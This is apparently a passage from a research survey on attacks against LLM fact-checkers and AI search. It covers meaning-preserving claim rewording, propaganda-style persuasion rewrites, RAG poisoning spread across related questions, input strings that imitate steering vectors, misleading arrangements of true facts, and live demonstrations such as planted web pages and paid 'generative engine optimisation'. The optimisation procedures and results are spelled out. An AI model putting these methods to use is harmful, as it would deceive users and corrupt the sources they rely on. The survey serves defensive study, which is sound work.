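Language models make it easy to reword a claim, but they often change its meaning. *AtomEval* (Cen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B to rewrite 400 false FEVER claims in five styles. Its software split each original claim into small statements, including details such as dates and negations, and checked whether every statement still followed from the new wording. To pass, a rewrite could add information but not lose any. This check agreed with human judgements on 87.5% of a sample.

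When Mistral-7B removed or weakened details, 78.4% of its rewrites changed the verdict of a fact-checker based on Gemma-7B, but only 0.27%, or one claim in 375, did so while keeping the original claim intact. A common filter that measures similarity of meaning would have missed this problem. GPT-4.1's rewrites in the same style succeeded 41.1% of the time without the filter, 40.3% with it, and 2.1% when the original claim had to stay intact. However, GPT-4.1's more complex rewrites, which added statements or made names ambiguous, changed 57.1% of an older BERT model's verdicts, and 51.7% while keeping the original claim intact.

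### Persuasion techniques

In *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026), Leite, Razuvayevskaya and colleagues tested whether the rhetoric of propaganda also misleads fact-checking models. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote each claim with 23 techniques, including slogans, name-calling, appeals to popularity and "flag waving" (appeals to patriotism or group pride). An annotator then judged 30 rewrites per technique against the correct evidence, without seeing the original claims. The researchers dropped the eight techniques whose rewrites kept the claim's correct label in 80% of cases or fewer. Appeals to fear kept it in only two of 30. For the other 15 techniques, 90.2% of the sampled rewrites kept their label, 8.2% could no longer be verified and 1.6% switched between true and false.

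The claims came from FEVER and FEVEROUS, which has longer claims and also uses tables and lists as evidence. Three small models trained for the task (RoBERTa, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B) answered "true" or "false". The table shows their accuracy when they received the correct evidence, so none of the losses come from poor retrieval. Synonym swaps were the most harmful of six older methods in this test. In the last column, the attacker sees how the model scores all 15 versions of a claim and picks the one on which it does worst.

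| Model and dataset | Original claims | Synonym swaps | Random persuasion technique | Worst of 15 techniques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, FEVER | 94.3% | 84.5% | 76.4% | 16.4% |
| RoBERTa, FEVEROUS | 89.4% | 85.7% | 72.6% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, FEVER | 90.3% | 81.5% | 76.1% | 12.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, FEVEROUS | 85.0% | 82.1% | 76.5% | 35.4% |
| Mistral 7B, FEVER | 91.4% | 83.3% | 76.0% | 15.0% |
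| Mistral 7B, FEVEROUS | 88.6% | 86.4% | 76.5% | 21.6% |

Rewording claims with a random technique mostly made models reject true claims, which would not help someone spread a falsehood. On FEVER, RoBERTa accepted 7.0% of the false claims it had previously rejected, but rejected 39.2% of the true claims it had previously accepted. One reason may be that the rewrites add something the evidence doesn't cover. If a true claim is reworded to say "Everyone is celebrating" the fact, the evidence supports the fact but not the celebration, and the models could not answer "not enough information".

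The worst-case figures are probably too low. About 9.8% of the sampled rewrites no longer matched their original label. If that happened independently and equally often for every technique, 79% of claims would have at least one such rewrite among their 15 versions (1 − 0.902¹⁵). An attacker looking for the version most likely to produce an answer that differs from the original label would often choose one of these. The datasets contain errors too. One published example of a supposedly false claim that fooled the model is that *Honeymoon* is Lana Del Rey's third major-label record, but the evidence printed beside it supports the claim.

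The next table covers the five techniques that made RoBERTa miss at least 5% of false claims on both datasets, even when it had the correct evidence. It also shows how much each technique reduced recall in the top five results of BM25, the retriever that matches words.

| Technique | False claims accepted, FEVER | False claims accepted, FEVEROUS | Fall in recall, FEVER | Fall in recall, FEVEROUS |
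|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation (vague wording) | 38% | 15% | 52.8 points | 55.5 points |
| Repetition | 25% | 10% | 8.7 points | 2.9 points |
| Slogan | 7% | 18% | 29.4 points | 28.8 points |
| Flag waving | 10% | 6% | 16.4 points | 11.9 points |
| Appeal to popularity | 5% | 6% | 9.0 points | 12.9 points |

Persuasion therefore harms both retrieval and judgement. Across all 15 techniques, BM25's recall fell by about 17 points on FEVER and 16 on FEVEROUS. Contriever, which compares meanings, lost 8 and 12 points. Leite and colleagues tested the two stages separately, so their results do not show how many of a complete system's errors each stage would cause. Repetition mainly affected judgement, because repeating words already in the claim hardly changes the search. Name-calling, whataboutism and other techniques that attack a person or change the subject rarely led the model to accept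 a false claim when it had the evidence.

Obfuscation did the most harm at both stages, but it also leaves the most doubt about whether the claim kept its meaning. One rewrite took the false claim that a bird's eggs hatch in 50 days and changed the time to "approximately one and a half months". The claim is still false, since the eggs take about 30 days according to the evidence. Another rewrite turned the claim that a film's ending is unrelated to Thanksgiving into a "nuanced disconnect from the holiday season", which is hard to call true or false. The annotator decided that 28 of the 30 sampled obfuscations had kept their label. Cen and colleagues' check would probably reject more of them, because it counts a lost detail as a change to the claim.

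### Fact-checkers that search the web

In DECEIVE-AFC, Ou and colleagues aimed their rewording at systems with live search. They used ten methods in three groups:

- **Misdirecting the search:** using rare synonyms, describing things instead of naming them, adding background details, and spreading the important words across several clauses.
- **Disrupting the model's reasoning:** adding true but irrelevant statements, complicated grammar, conditional or speculative phrasing, and double negatives.
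- **Adding steps:** replacing names with descriptions that the system must work out first, or turning a simple fact into a chain of relationships.

GPT-4o wrote the rewordings and revised them for up to ten rounds. The attacker practised on GPT-4o-search-preview, a model with web search, and then tried the finished claims on three other systems, HiSS, LEMMA and DEFAME.

During revision, a reworded claim counted as keeping the original meaning if its cosine similarity to the original was at least 0.85 and another model judged that each version implied the other. The final evaluation lowered the similarity threshold to 0.7 and required only that the two versions not contradict each other. People then checked the claims that passed only this looser test. This check is important because a claim that has lost a detail does not contradict the original. However, Ou and colleagues do not report how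 many claims these people checked or how often they agreed.

Testing the meaning during revision also made the attack more successful. Without this test, the practice model's verdict changed for 43.3% of claims instead of 42.1%, but nearly half of those changes failed the final evaluation, and the rate of valid successes fell from 36.6% to 23.1%.

The experiment used 1,642 real claims from a dataset called MOCHEG, about half of them true.

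| System | Accuracy on original claims | Accuracy after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-search-preview (used for practice) | 90.5% | 57.4% |
| DEFAME | 78.7% | 53.7% |
| HiSS | 77.5% | 61.9% |
| LEMMA | 66.1% | 51.1% |

DEFAME and LEMMA did little better on the reworded claims than guessing, which would give about 50%. Ou and colleagues do not name the models that HiSS, LEMMA and DEFAME ran on, or say how many of the new errors were false claims that passed as true. They also did not give the systems the original evidence with the reworded claims, so it is unclear whether the new errors came from bad searches or bad judgement.

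Some of the loss in accuracy may have occurred because rewording made published fact-checks harder to find. GPT-4o-search-preview often found a fact-check of the exact original claim, which helps explain its high accuracy on the originals. A new rumour has no published fact-check, so the same rewording could have a different effect on it.

*CAMOUFLAGE* (Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2025) directly tested a commercial service, Perplexity's Sonar model. GPT-4o could reword each claim up to ten times and saw only whether the service called it true or false. The rewording changed 19.95% of Sonar's correct verdicts. Success rates were 30% and 40% on two research systems that searched Google, and 97% on ClaimBuster, an older system whose "not enough information" answers counted as errors.

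The successful rewrites were longer and harder to read than the originals, and used more words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". Those words can change what a claim asserts. "Inspectors reportedly found cracks" can be true if a newspaper reported cracks, even if the inspectors found none. Every rewrite had to pass two similarity checks and a GPT-4o check that it meant the same as the original, but human annotators did not always agree about whether the meanings matched in a validation sample.

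### Attacks and ordinary speech

Vague wording doesn't show that someone is trying to mislead a fact-checker. Bethany and colleagues used claims from LIAR-New, a collection of 1,957 real political statements. Of these, 30% are labeled hard to check because they lack important context, and another 23% are labeled impossible to check. *BiCon-Gate* (Park and Zubiaga, 2026) uses a collection of conversations in which 42.1% of the claims contain a pronoun, which may refer to something said earlier.

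Fact-checking systems have trouble with everyday claims even without an attack. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) tested Sanctuary, the runner-up in the competition that AIC CTU won. Its F1 score, averaged over the possible verdicts, was 0.70 on scientific claims written by experts but about 0.31 on climate claims from social media. Informal language may explain only part of the gap, because Sanctuary also had 76 times as many scientific abstracts to search for the climate claims.

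If a careful reader could still work out exactly what a claim means, the system should be able to check it, whatever the author intended. This applies to the first two rewordings of the Orle Bridge claim and to loaded claims with a factual core. For example, a system can check whether the inspectors found cracks and state that it has not judged whether "every true Tarnwicker" should be angry about them.

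If rewording removes the detail that made a claim false, "not enough information" may be the right verdict, and an experiment that counts it as a failure overstates the weakness. But the vague version can still do harm. People in Tarnwick who have heard the rumour may take "one of Tarnwick's bridges" to mean the Orle Bridge, and a "supported" label would seem to confirm the rumour. The system could reduce this risk by stating which bridge its evidence concerns.

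Rewriting a claim in plain language before checking it helps systems handle both attacks and ordinary speech, but it can introduce errors. In tests by Bethany and colleagues, simplification cut the attack's success rate by 40% to 65%, depending on the system. Park and Zubiaga cite an experiment in which replacing pronouns with names raised document recall from 56.9% to 67.0% but lowered the accuracy of the verdicts from 44.1% to 42.7%, partly because some pronouns were matched to the wrong names. Similarly, if simplification removes "reportedly", the system may refute a statement the speaker never made.

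## Passages that steer a verdict while appearing to be about something else

The planted passages and reworded claims described so far were all about the subject they were meant to affect. Someone checking sources about the Orle Bridge would open a page about the bridge, but might not open one about shop deliveries or a walk to the station. Researchers have tried to exploit this by slanting the answers to neighbouring questions, adding stories that have no bearing on the decision, and searching for text that imitates a change made inside the model. Others have misled models using only true statements about the subject, so a checker would find nothing false.

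### Influence spread over related questions

Among earlier attacks on opinions, FlippedRAG pushes the answer to a single question towards a chosen stance, and Topic-FlipRAG does the same for a set of questions on one topic. LIAR poisons documents to affect a group of similar questions, while UniC-RAG plants instructions that work across a fixed list of questions. In *DiscourseFlip*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that such attacks are easy to isolate, because anyone who suspects tampering will test questions about the topic itself.

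DiscourseFlip starts from a *root topic*, such as whether the stock market has an AI bubble. GPT-5-mini expands it into a tree of subtopics, people and events, and the software keeps those that match a Wikipedia entry. Each one kept becomes a node in a network and has one opinion question. The AI bubble network includes questions about Microsoft's shares and the dot-com bubble. The experiments used 40 root topics from politics, sport, entertainment and society, with an average of 146 questions each.

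For a planted document p, let S(p) be the set of questions for which the retriever returns p and the answer moves to the attacker's stance. The attacker looks for the set of documents P that maximises

coverage = |S(p₁) ∪ S(p₂) ∪ … ∪ S(p_M)| / |N(A)|

where M is the number of documents the attacker can plant. The union sign (∪) means that a question counts once, however many documents affect it. A document that changes a few new answers is therefore worth more than one that changes many answers already won.

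Finding the best set of documents would take too long, so the attack builds a set one document at a time. It links questions if their searches return similar documents or if a language model judges them to be connected by cause or logic, then divides the questions into clusters. It writes a document for the most central cluster not yet covered, tries it on a stand-in model and revises it until the answers take the intended stance. It then tries to extend the document to neighbouring clusters, and undoes any extension that fails. A final edit makes the document easier to retrieve.

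Gong and colleagues planted ten documents per root topic and tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, giving each model five retrieved passages per question. The ranges below include results from both models, for attempts to promote the topic and attempts to discredit it.

| Retriever | Questions for which it returned a planted document | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| BGE | 39–44% | 27–33% |
| DPR | 21–23% | 14–18% |
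| Qwen3-Embedding | 13–16% | 12–14% |

Some of the answers counted in this coverage changed for reasons other than the attack. With Qwen3-Embedding, PoisonedRAG's documents reached the model for only 0.8% to 1.4% of questions, yet 4.5% to 5.9% of the answers counted as moved, so at least three to five percentage points must have had another cause. If the same happened with DiscourseFlip, its real effect with that retriever was closer to 8% or 9%.

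The paper reports that DiscourseFlip uses 6.8 documents per 100 questions, compared with 20 for UniC-RAG, 23.8 for Topic-FlipRAG and 500 for PoisonedRAG. This figure comes from dividing 10 documents by the 146 questions targeted, but the answers to most of those questions did not change. Per 100 answers changed, DiscourseFlip uses about 21 to 57 documents, depending on the retriever. That is still far fewer than PoisonedRAG, which uses five documents for every question.

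Anyone who opened a planted document would see which issue it was about. The writing instructions published with the paper call for one-sided arguments about the root topic, and one step makes that topic the subject of every sentence. The user's question, however, looks unrelated. For example, it may be about a company's shares when the document argues about an AI bubble.

The test setup also made it hard for the models to reject misleading text. Gong and colleagues told them to treat the retrieved text as absolute truth and used versions that other developers had altered to refuse less often. A commercial assistant told to weigh its sources might change fewer answers.

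### What an audit of the central questions misses

Suppose Tarnwick is debating whether to permanently ban lorries from the Orle Bridge, and people ask an assistant 100 related questions. Five are directly about the ban, and the other 95 are about topics such as shop deliveries, traffic noise and the future of the cattle market.

An attacker's first document changes 18 answers. One candidate for the second document would change 15, but 12 of those have already changed, so the total would rise only to 21. Another candidate would change 12 answers, all of them new, for a total of 30. An attacker following the coverage objective would therefore choose the candidate that changes 12. If none of the 30 is among the central five, an auditor who tests only those five will find nothing wrong, although the assistant's answers now favour the attacker on nearly a third of the other questions.

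An auditor who picked five of the 100 questions at random would miss all the changed answers 16% of the time. With ten questions, the chance falls to about 2%. If the attack had changed only 15 answers, as might happen with a stronger retriever, an auditor who checked five questions would miss them all 44% of the time.

An auditor who picks a changed answer also has to recognise that it was changed. Questions about whether a ban would hurt the cattle market have no agreed answer, so an answer that leans slightly against the ban can look reasonable. The auditor would need to compare it with an answer produced without the planted documents.

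The example assumes that the attack doesn't affect the central answers, which could happen if the assistant's developer protected them. When Gong and colleagues told the model to stay neutral on the root topic, DiscourseFlip kept about 60% of its coverage.

### Whether people noticed

The user study involved 81 students and two root topics, Joe Biden and LeBron James. One group questioned a clean system, and another questioned a manipulated one. In the group with the manipulated system, 51.85% moved towards the intended stance, with an average shift of about 23%, while opinions in the clean-system group stayed largely stable. The percentages fit groups of 27, so about 14 people moved. With so few participants, the true share could plausibly be from 34% to 69%.

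A third group used the manipulated system and judged whether its answers were biased or manipulated. These were their conclusions:

| Conclusion | Joe Biden | LeBron James |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the real target | 22% | 7% |
| Thought something else was the target | 52% | 41% |
| Saw no manipulation | 26% | 52% |

On average, over 85% of participants saw no manipulation or misidentified its target. But for the Biden topic, about three-quarters thought something had been manipulated. Participants found it easier to suspect manipulation than to identify its target. It is unclear how many of these suspicions the attack caused, because no group looked for manipulation in the clean system's answers.

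### Irrelevant stories and moral verdicts

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), Shaw, Hahn and colleagues added short stories unrelated to the question, unlike DiscourseFlip's documents, which have at least some connection with it. The idea came from psychology experiments in which incidental conditions, such as lawnmower noise, seemed to affect how willing people were to help others.

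The stories came from a collection that psychologists had already rated for pleasantness. The researchers chose ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant ones, removed anything extreme enough to excuse bad behaviour, and rewrote them to address the reader as "you". Nobody optimised the wording to change a model's answer. A neutral story describes brushing out a hairdo after a party, and an unpleasant one describes being grabbed by a drunk man outside a train station.

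In one test, each model read a story and chose between two actions, one of which was clearly right, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run. In another, each model judged 500 everyday situations as good, acceptable or wrong. The table shows the average probability each model gave to the right action and to the verdict "wrong".

| Model | Right action, no story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story | "Wrong", no story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
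|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100.0% | 99.7% | 98.6% | 55.0% | 61.2% | 86.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.5% | 97.8% | 95.5% | 51.3% | 46.7% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 75.1% | 66.0% | 44.2% | 51.7% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.3% | 98.8% | 95.4% | 56.2% | 43.1% | 80.7% |

Unpleasant stories hardly affected three models' choices in clear cases, and GPT-4.1's small drop relative to neutral stories was not statistically significant. Unpleasant stories lowered Llama's probability of choosing the right action by 30 percentage points, but neutral stories lowered it by 21, so most of the drop came from having any extra text.

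The judgements of everyday situations changed much more. All four models were 24 to 53 points more likely to answer "wrong" after an unpleasant story than after a neutral one. Gemma answered "wrong" for nearly every situation, which suggests that it had stopped distinguishing between them.

An attacker could not easily reproduce this on a web page, because the story in the second test was part of the system prompt, the developer's instructions that a model reads before the user's message. The wording may also have made the stories seem relevant. A model told that "you" had an unpleasant experience and "later" faced a decision could reasonably treat both as part of one story. When Qwen3 4B wrote out its reasoning, it considered whether the experience might have put the person in a bad mood. The stories still changed the verdicts on longer dilemmas from Reddit, but the direction varied by model.

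An earlier conversation seems to change a model's answers to general factual questions less than its answers about the conversation's own subject. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Gemma 3 27B answered 99% of general factual questions correctly with no earlier conversation and 95% after one about consciousness or chakras. Its accuracy on questions about consciousness fell from 86.4% to 36.4% after the conversation about consciousness.

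### Text that imitates a change inside the model

Each layer of a model turns text into lists of numbers called *activations*. Researchers can change the model's behaviour by adding a *steering vector* to these numbers. To make a model answer in German, for example, they average its activations on German examples, subtract the average for English ones, and add the difference as the model runs. This requires access to the model's internals. If ordinary input could have the same effect, someone might be able to steer a model without appearing to ask it for anything.

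Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, tested this with small open models. The method adds the German vector to the model and records the resulting activations as a target. It then removes the vector and searches for a string of 20 tokens to put after the user's prompt, swapping tokens to minimise

loss = sum of |activations with the string − target activations|²

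The sum covers four layers and the fixed positions between the user's text and the model's reply. Suppose the target at one position is (4, 6). A string that produces (4, 5) has a loss of 1, and one that produces (2, 6) has a loss of 4, so the search keeps the first.

Given 30 English prompts, each with its own string, Gemma 2 2B answered in German 86.7% of the time, Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 4B 96.7%, and Llama 3.2 3B every time. Adding the vector directly to Gemma at the same positions produced German answers 90% of the time, so the strings reproduced nearly all of the vector's effect on Gemma's choice of language.

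The strings were mostly unreadable. Akar also trained a single string for many prompts, and had GPT-5.5 rewrite it as fluent text halfway through the search. The finished strings worked on 96.7% of new prompts with Gemma and 100% with Llama 3.2 3B, but the search kept swapping tokens after the rewrite, with nothing to keep the text fluent. When the rewrite came at the end instead, the strings worked on 70.0% of prompts with Gemma and 93.3% with Llama. When Llama 3.1 8B did the final rewrite, they never worked. Even the fluent versions may not have hidden their purpose, since a good rewrite of a string that produces German might simply ask for German.

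*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that, under assumptions that fit ordinary models, almost surely no prompt exactly reproduces a steered internal state. A model can receive only a limited number of prompts, and each produces one point in a continuous space, so adding a vector almost always gives a state between those points. This is compatible with Akar's result, despite the apparent conflict, because Akar's strings only came close to the steered state, and a string can produce the same behaviour without matching it exactly. The proof is a good reason not to assume that text can produce every behaviour that steering can, but it doesn't rule out useful approximations.

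Neither study tried to change a verdict. Answering in German is a simple, general behaviour that models can already produce, whereas calling a particular claim supported depends on the claim and its evidence. *Shaping the Document, Not the Model* (2026) comes closer to factual questions by searching for a suffix that makes a model accept a passage saying that the BBC develops macOS. The suffix is not written as an instruction, but the passage states the falsehood openly, so its surface topic reveals the claim it promotes.

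### Whether an off-topic passage can change a factual verdict

*JevOut* (2026), by Xu, Song and colleagues, comes closest to testing whether a fluent, innocent-looking passage can change a factual answer. They tested four small typed decision models on questions about knowledge, reasoning, law and choosing software tools. For each question that a model answered correctly, they picked one wrong answer as the target. A language model then proposed background sentences, a checker rejected any that changed which answer was correct, and the search built on those that moved probability towards the target.

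In one example, a system called Jev gave the correct answer to a question about climate ethics a probability of 97%. When a sentence about consequences for future generations was added, Jev gave a probability of 54% to the wrong answer that the sentence was meant to promote. The added sentence did not affect the definition the question asked for.

| System | One neutral sentence | One sentence written for the target | Search with up to 64 tries |
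|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 2.2% | 16.9% | 61.4% |
| OpenSourceJev | 6.4% | 16.2% | 72.6% |
| Von | 7.6% | 21.6% | 73.2% |
| Plain Qwen3 1.7B | 8.4% | 18.6% | 64.9% |

The figures are the shares of correct answers that changed to the target. The neutral sentence had only one try, so its score should be compared with the middle column. Repeated tries account for much of the rest. With 64 fresh tries and no refinement, 48.0% of Jev's answers changed.

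Reviewers who did not know the target or the outcome checked 250 of the successful additions. By majority vote, they judged that 91.6% were natural, left the correct answer unchanged and contained no evidence that would decide the question differently. The results are therefore good evidence that harmless-looking text can steer a factual choice. However, the added sentences were related to the question, and the researchers placed them directly in the input. Von has only 395 million parameters, and two of the other systems use a model with 1.7 billion, so a large model that reasons before answering might be much harder to mislead.

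Other experiments show that extra text can make models less accurate, but not that an attacker can choose which wrong answer they give. In *DAGGER* (2026), distracting details in maths problems lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 3B from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set, while reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points. Details about related people or things did the most harm. In *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026), even true statements lowered accuracy on a set of factual questions, though false ones lowered it more. If a verdict can only be "supported" or "refuted", any wrong answer is the one the attacker wants, but when there are more options it may be a different one.

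Nobody appears to have shown that a fluent passage on a wholly unrelated subject can reliably change a factual verdict. The texts that came closest stayed on the subject, were unreadable, or changed moral judgements rather than factual ones. It would also be hard to get an off-topic passage to the model, because retrievers select text that is similar to the question. An attacker could put the passage on an otherwise relevant page, but a person checking the sources would then have a reason to open that page.

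A convincing test would compare passages optimised to change a verdict with the same number of unoptimised passages on equally unrelated subjects. It would also need to use new claims, because trying enough texts on one claim will sometimes change the verdict by chance.

### True facts that mislead

An attacker can also stay on the subject and mislead people with true statements, which psychologists call *paltering*. *Lying with Truths* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called Generative Montage that automates this. Three model-driven agents select true fragments, arrange them to suggest a false cause, and check the result. Separate accounts then post the fragments as if independently.

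The paper defines two conditions. A fragment e has *local truth* if it is fully consistent with what really happened. A set of fragments E is a *global lie* if it makes the false explanation more believable than the real one:

P(false explanation | E) > P(real explanation | E)

Suppose three accounts post about Tarnwick. One says that inspectors examined the Orle Bridge on Monday, another that cracks were found in a Tarnwick bridge on Tuesday, and another that the council closed the Orle Bridge to lorries on Wednesday. All three statements are true, but the cracks were in the railway viaduct. A reader who joins the posts into one story will conclude that the council closed the Orle Bridge to lorries because of cracks.

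In simulations based on real rumours, such attacks succeeded 74.4% of the time against commercial models and 70.6% against open ones. Models specialised for reasoning were more susceptible. *Lying with Truths* suggests that this is because they do more to connect the fragments, and so infer the false link themselves.

One true sentence can be enough to change a model's verdict. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a full piece of evidence and added a sentence that the evidence supported. The sentence targets the unstated step from the evidence to the conclusion. In one case, a model had correctly found that some code was vulnerable because it let attackers insert web content. Given an added note that correctly said the code wrote to memory within safe limits, the model called the code safe with 98% confidence, although the note had nothing to do with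 the flaw.

A simple model in the paper explains when one sentence should work. Let γ be the right answer's lead over its nearest rival, d the part of that lead that depends on one step of reasoning, and η the largest fraction by which a true sentence can weaken that step. The answer changes if

η × d > γ

If an answer leads by 3 and one step contributes 5, a sentence that weakens the step by 70% removes 3.5 and reverses the answer, while a sentence that weakens it by 50% removes only 2.5 and leaves the answer unchanged. The attacker therefore looks for a step that matters to the answer and has a real limitation to point out.

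GPT-5.6 Luna wrote the sentences for 18 target models, including itself. For four of them, the table gives the share of initially correct answers that changed. In the "ten tries" columns, the attacker could test up to ten sentences separately on the target. In the other columns, it chose one sentence without seeing any response.

| Model | Medical, ten tries | Medical, no feedback | Code, ten tries | Code, no feedback |
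|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 47.6% | 26.8% | 42.9% | 20.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 59.6% | 36.6% | 57.6% | 32.0% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 48.7% | 28.3% | 97.2% | 83.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B (distilled) | 76.7% | 40.3% | 99.3% | 73.1% |

The code results for the open models make the attack look more damaging than it was. Half the code samples were vulnerable, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the ten open models averaged only 54.4% accuracy before the attack. Many of the correct answers that the attack changed were probably lucky guesses.

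With three tries, sentences aimed at an important step changed 46% of Luna's correct answers, almost twice the 24% changed by sentences aimed at an unimportant step. Neutral restatements of the evidence changed 19.5%, which suggests that some of the changes came from ordinary instability rather than the attack.

Checking the sentence for truth would rarely have stopped the attack. When Luna checked the sentences that had misled it, it judged 83.1% of the medical ones and 90.9% of those about code to be supported by the evidence and also failed to identify them as the added text. It found invented facts in 11.9% of the successful medical sentences.

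These attacks are hard to call false information, because a fact-checker could correctly mark every sentence "supported". In the Tarnwick example, the error is an unstated connection. To catch it, the checker would have to work out what readers are likely to infer and judge that inference as a separate claim.

The added sentences in *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* pose a harder problem, because they look like caveats an honest reviewer might write. There is a good argument that they should still not change the answer, because a perfect reasoner would learn nothing from a sentence that follows from evidence it already has. But people and models overlook things, and a reminder of a real limitation can correct a mistake as well as cause one. In a medical study, the reminder may even expose a weakness in the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. A reader cannot tell from the wording alone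 whether the writer chose a fact to inform or to mislead.

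## Demonstrations on live search and research assistants

In most of the experiments so far, researchers gave misleading text directly to a model or added it to a stored collection. A few people have instead published such text on the open web and asked commercial assistants about it. Others have tested close copies of these products to avoid misleading real users.

### The hot-dog champion and the invented update

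In February 2026, the BBC published a test by its technology reporter Thomas Germain, who described it in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Germain wrote a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on a personal website with little traffic. The page ranked reporters by their results in a South Dakota contest and put Germain first. The others were either invented or real reporters who had given permission. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, the page credited Germain with eating 7.5 hot dogs at the contest, which does not exist.

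Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the ranking. Anthropic's Claude was not, but the test cannot show whether it recognised the joke or did not find the page.

A second page, about traffic police who were good at hula-hooping, also worked. When the Scientific American interviewer searched for the subject during the recording, the AI Overview named two of Germain's invented officers.

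Germain got the idea from Lily Ray, a specialist in search engine optimisation (making pages rank higher in search results). Ray explains in *The AI Slop Loop* that in January 2026 she published an AI-written article about a change to Google's ranking system that never happened. The article said Google had approved the change "between slices of leftover pizza". Within 24 hours, AI Overviews repeated the story, and when Ray asked about the pizza, it connected the detail to real mistakes that Google's AI had made about pizza in 2024. ChatGPT also repeated the story, but warned that it did not match Google's official announcements. Ray's site was well known in its field, which may have helped, so Germain's little-visited site provided a useful second test.

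Google and OpenAI told Germain that they knew about the problem and were working on it. Google blamed data voids, which are questions that few reliable pages cover, and said it was trying to stop AI Overviews from appearing for those questions.

After the publicity, Gizmodo found that AI Overviews no longer named any hot-dog champion. ChatGPT first made up its own ranking and then, when asked for real information, described Germain's title as fake. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried to take the title with a page about a later contest, but the assistant still named Germain. Germain thinks this happened because the BBC article and several blogs had repeated the original claim, even though the BBC article said it was false.

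These tests show that one page could supply an assistant's answer on a particular day, but not how often this happens to ordinary users. The hot-dog question was also an unusually easy target because no genuine page answered it.

### Companies that want to be recommended

Germain also found companies influencing AI answers for profit. Gizmodo reports that one brand of cannabis gummies got an AI tool to repeat its false claim that the product is "free from side effects". AI answers about the best hair transplant clinics in Turkey and the best companies for gold retirement accounts came from press releases promoting the businesses that the answers recommended. These cases are better evidence of real misuse than a joke page, but nobody has measured how common they are.

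A recommendation from an assistant can bring a company customers, and an industry called *generative engine optimisation* (GEO) now helps companies get recommended for a fee. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) found 13 providers, whose entry prices for English-language services ranged from $29 to $2,500 a month. Most offered to monitor AI answers and write content, and some also placed posts on other sites. Moderators of Reddit's biohacking forum told 404 Media that sellers of peptides and hormone treatments were secretly posting there to influence chatbots (*Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*).

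*Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2025) had already demonstrated the commercial version of the attack, under the name *preference manipulation attacks*. A seller adds text to a web page so that a model choosing between sellers will favour that seller or reject its rivals. The attacks worked on the live search assistants Bing and Perplexity. As Smirnov (2026) notes in *Exploring LLM biases to manipulate AI search overview*, they relied mainly on invisible instructions to the model, so they were a form of prompt injection.

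Nestaas and colleagues also argued that sellers face a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Tarnwick has two hotels. If only one manipulates the assistant, it takes guests from the other, so both have a reason to do it. If both do, neither gains much and visitors get worse advice.

In May 2026, Google extended its spam rules to cover attempts to manipulate generative AI responses in its search engine, according to Gizmodo's *Google’s Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI*. Google may lower the ranking of a site that breaks these rules or remove it from the results.

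### Ordinary posts on ten live services

Liu and colleagues ran a larger live test in March and April 2026. They first asked ten AI search services 120 questions and recorded which websites the services cited. Many of these sites let anyone publish. The researchers then opened ordinary accounts on nine sites and posted 27 articles, one per site on each of three topics. Every article contained markers, such as an invented phrase or number, so the researchers could recognise its content in later answers.

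| Topic | Services that cited an article | Answers citing an article | Answers containing a marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Debate about technology | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

The percentages cover only the answers a service gave from the day it first cited an article on that topic, so they exclude services that never did. Of the 1,004 answers in the first week, 17.5% cited an article and 7.5% contained a marker. If each topic accounted for a third of those answers, about 39% of the answers on the invented concept cited an article, compared with about 5% of those on the technology debate, and only about 1% of the debate answers contained a marker.

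Of these live tests, the debate came closest to a contested question with many existing sources. The lower figures suggest that other coverage makes an attacker's job harder, but the topics also differed in other ways. A marker shows that an answer used an article, but not whether it adopted the article's opinion. The researchers avoided health, finance and politics, so the test does not show how easily someone could change an answer on those subjects.

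The choice of website mattered more than the number of posts. In five comparisons, an article on a site that the services often cited always appeared in an answer before a matching article on a site they rarely or never cited. The less-cited sites needed 20 posts for their best result. A WordPress site run by the researchers got no citations within a week, even with 40 posts. Germain's personal site had succeeded within a day, but his question had no competing answers, and his site may also have had a better reputation with search engines.

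Liu and colleagues also paid a GEO company $14 to promote an invented research topic. Within 28 minutes, the company had published 13 posts on five Chinese sites. An hour later, the Chinese assistant Doubao cited one of them and repeated its markers. This was a single purchase, so it shows that the service can work but not how reliably.

The researchers afterwards deleted their own articles and asked for the purchased posts to be removed, but Doubao was still citing articles about the invented concept during the four days after their deletion.

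### Research agents and the 13 words

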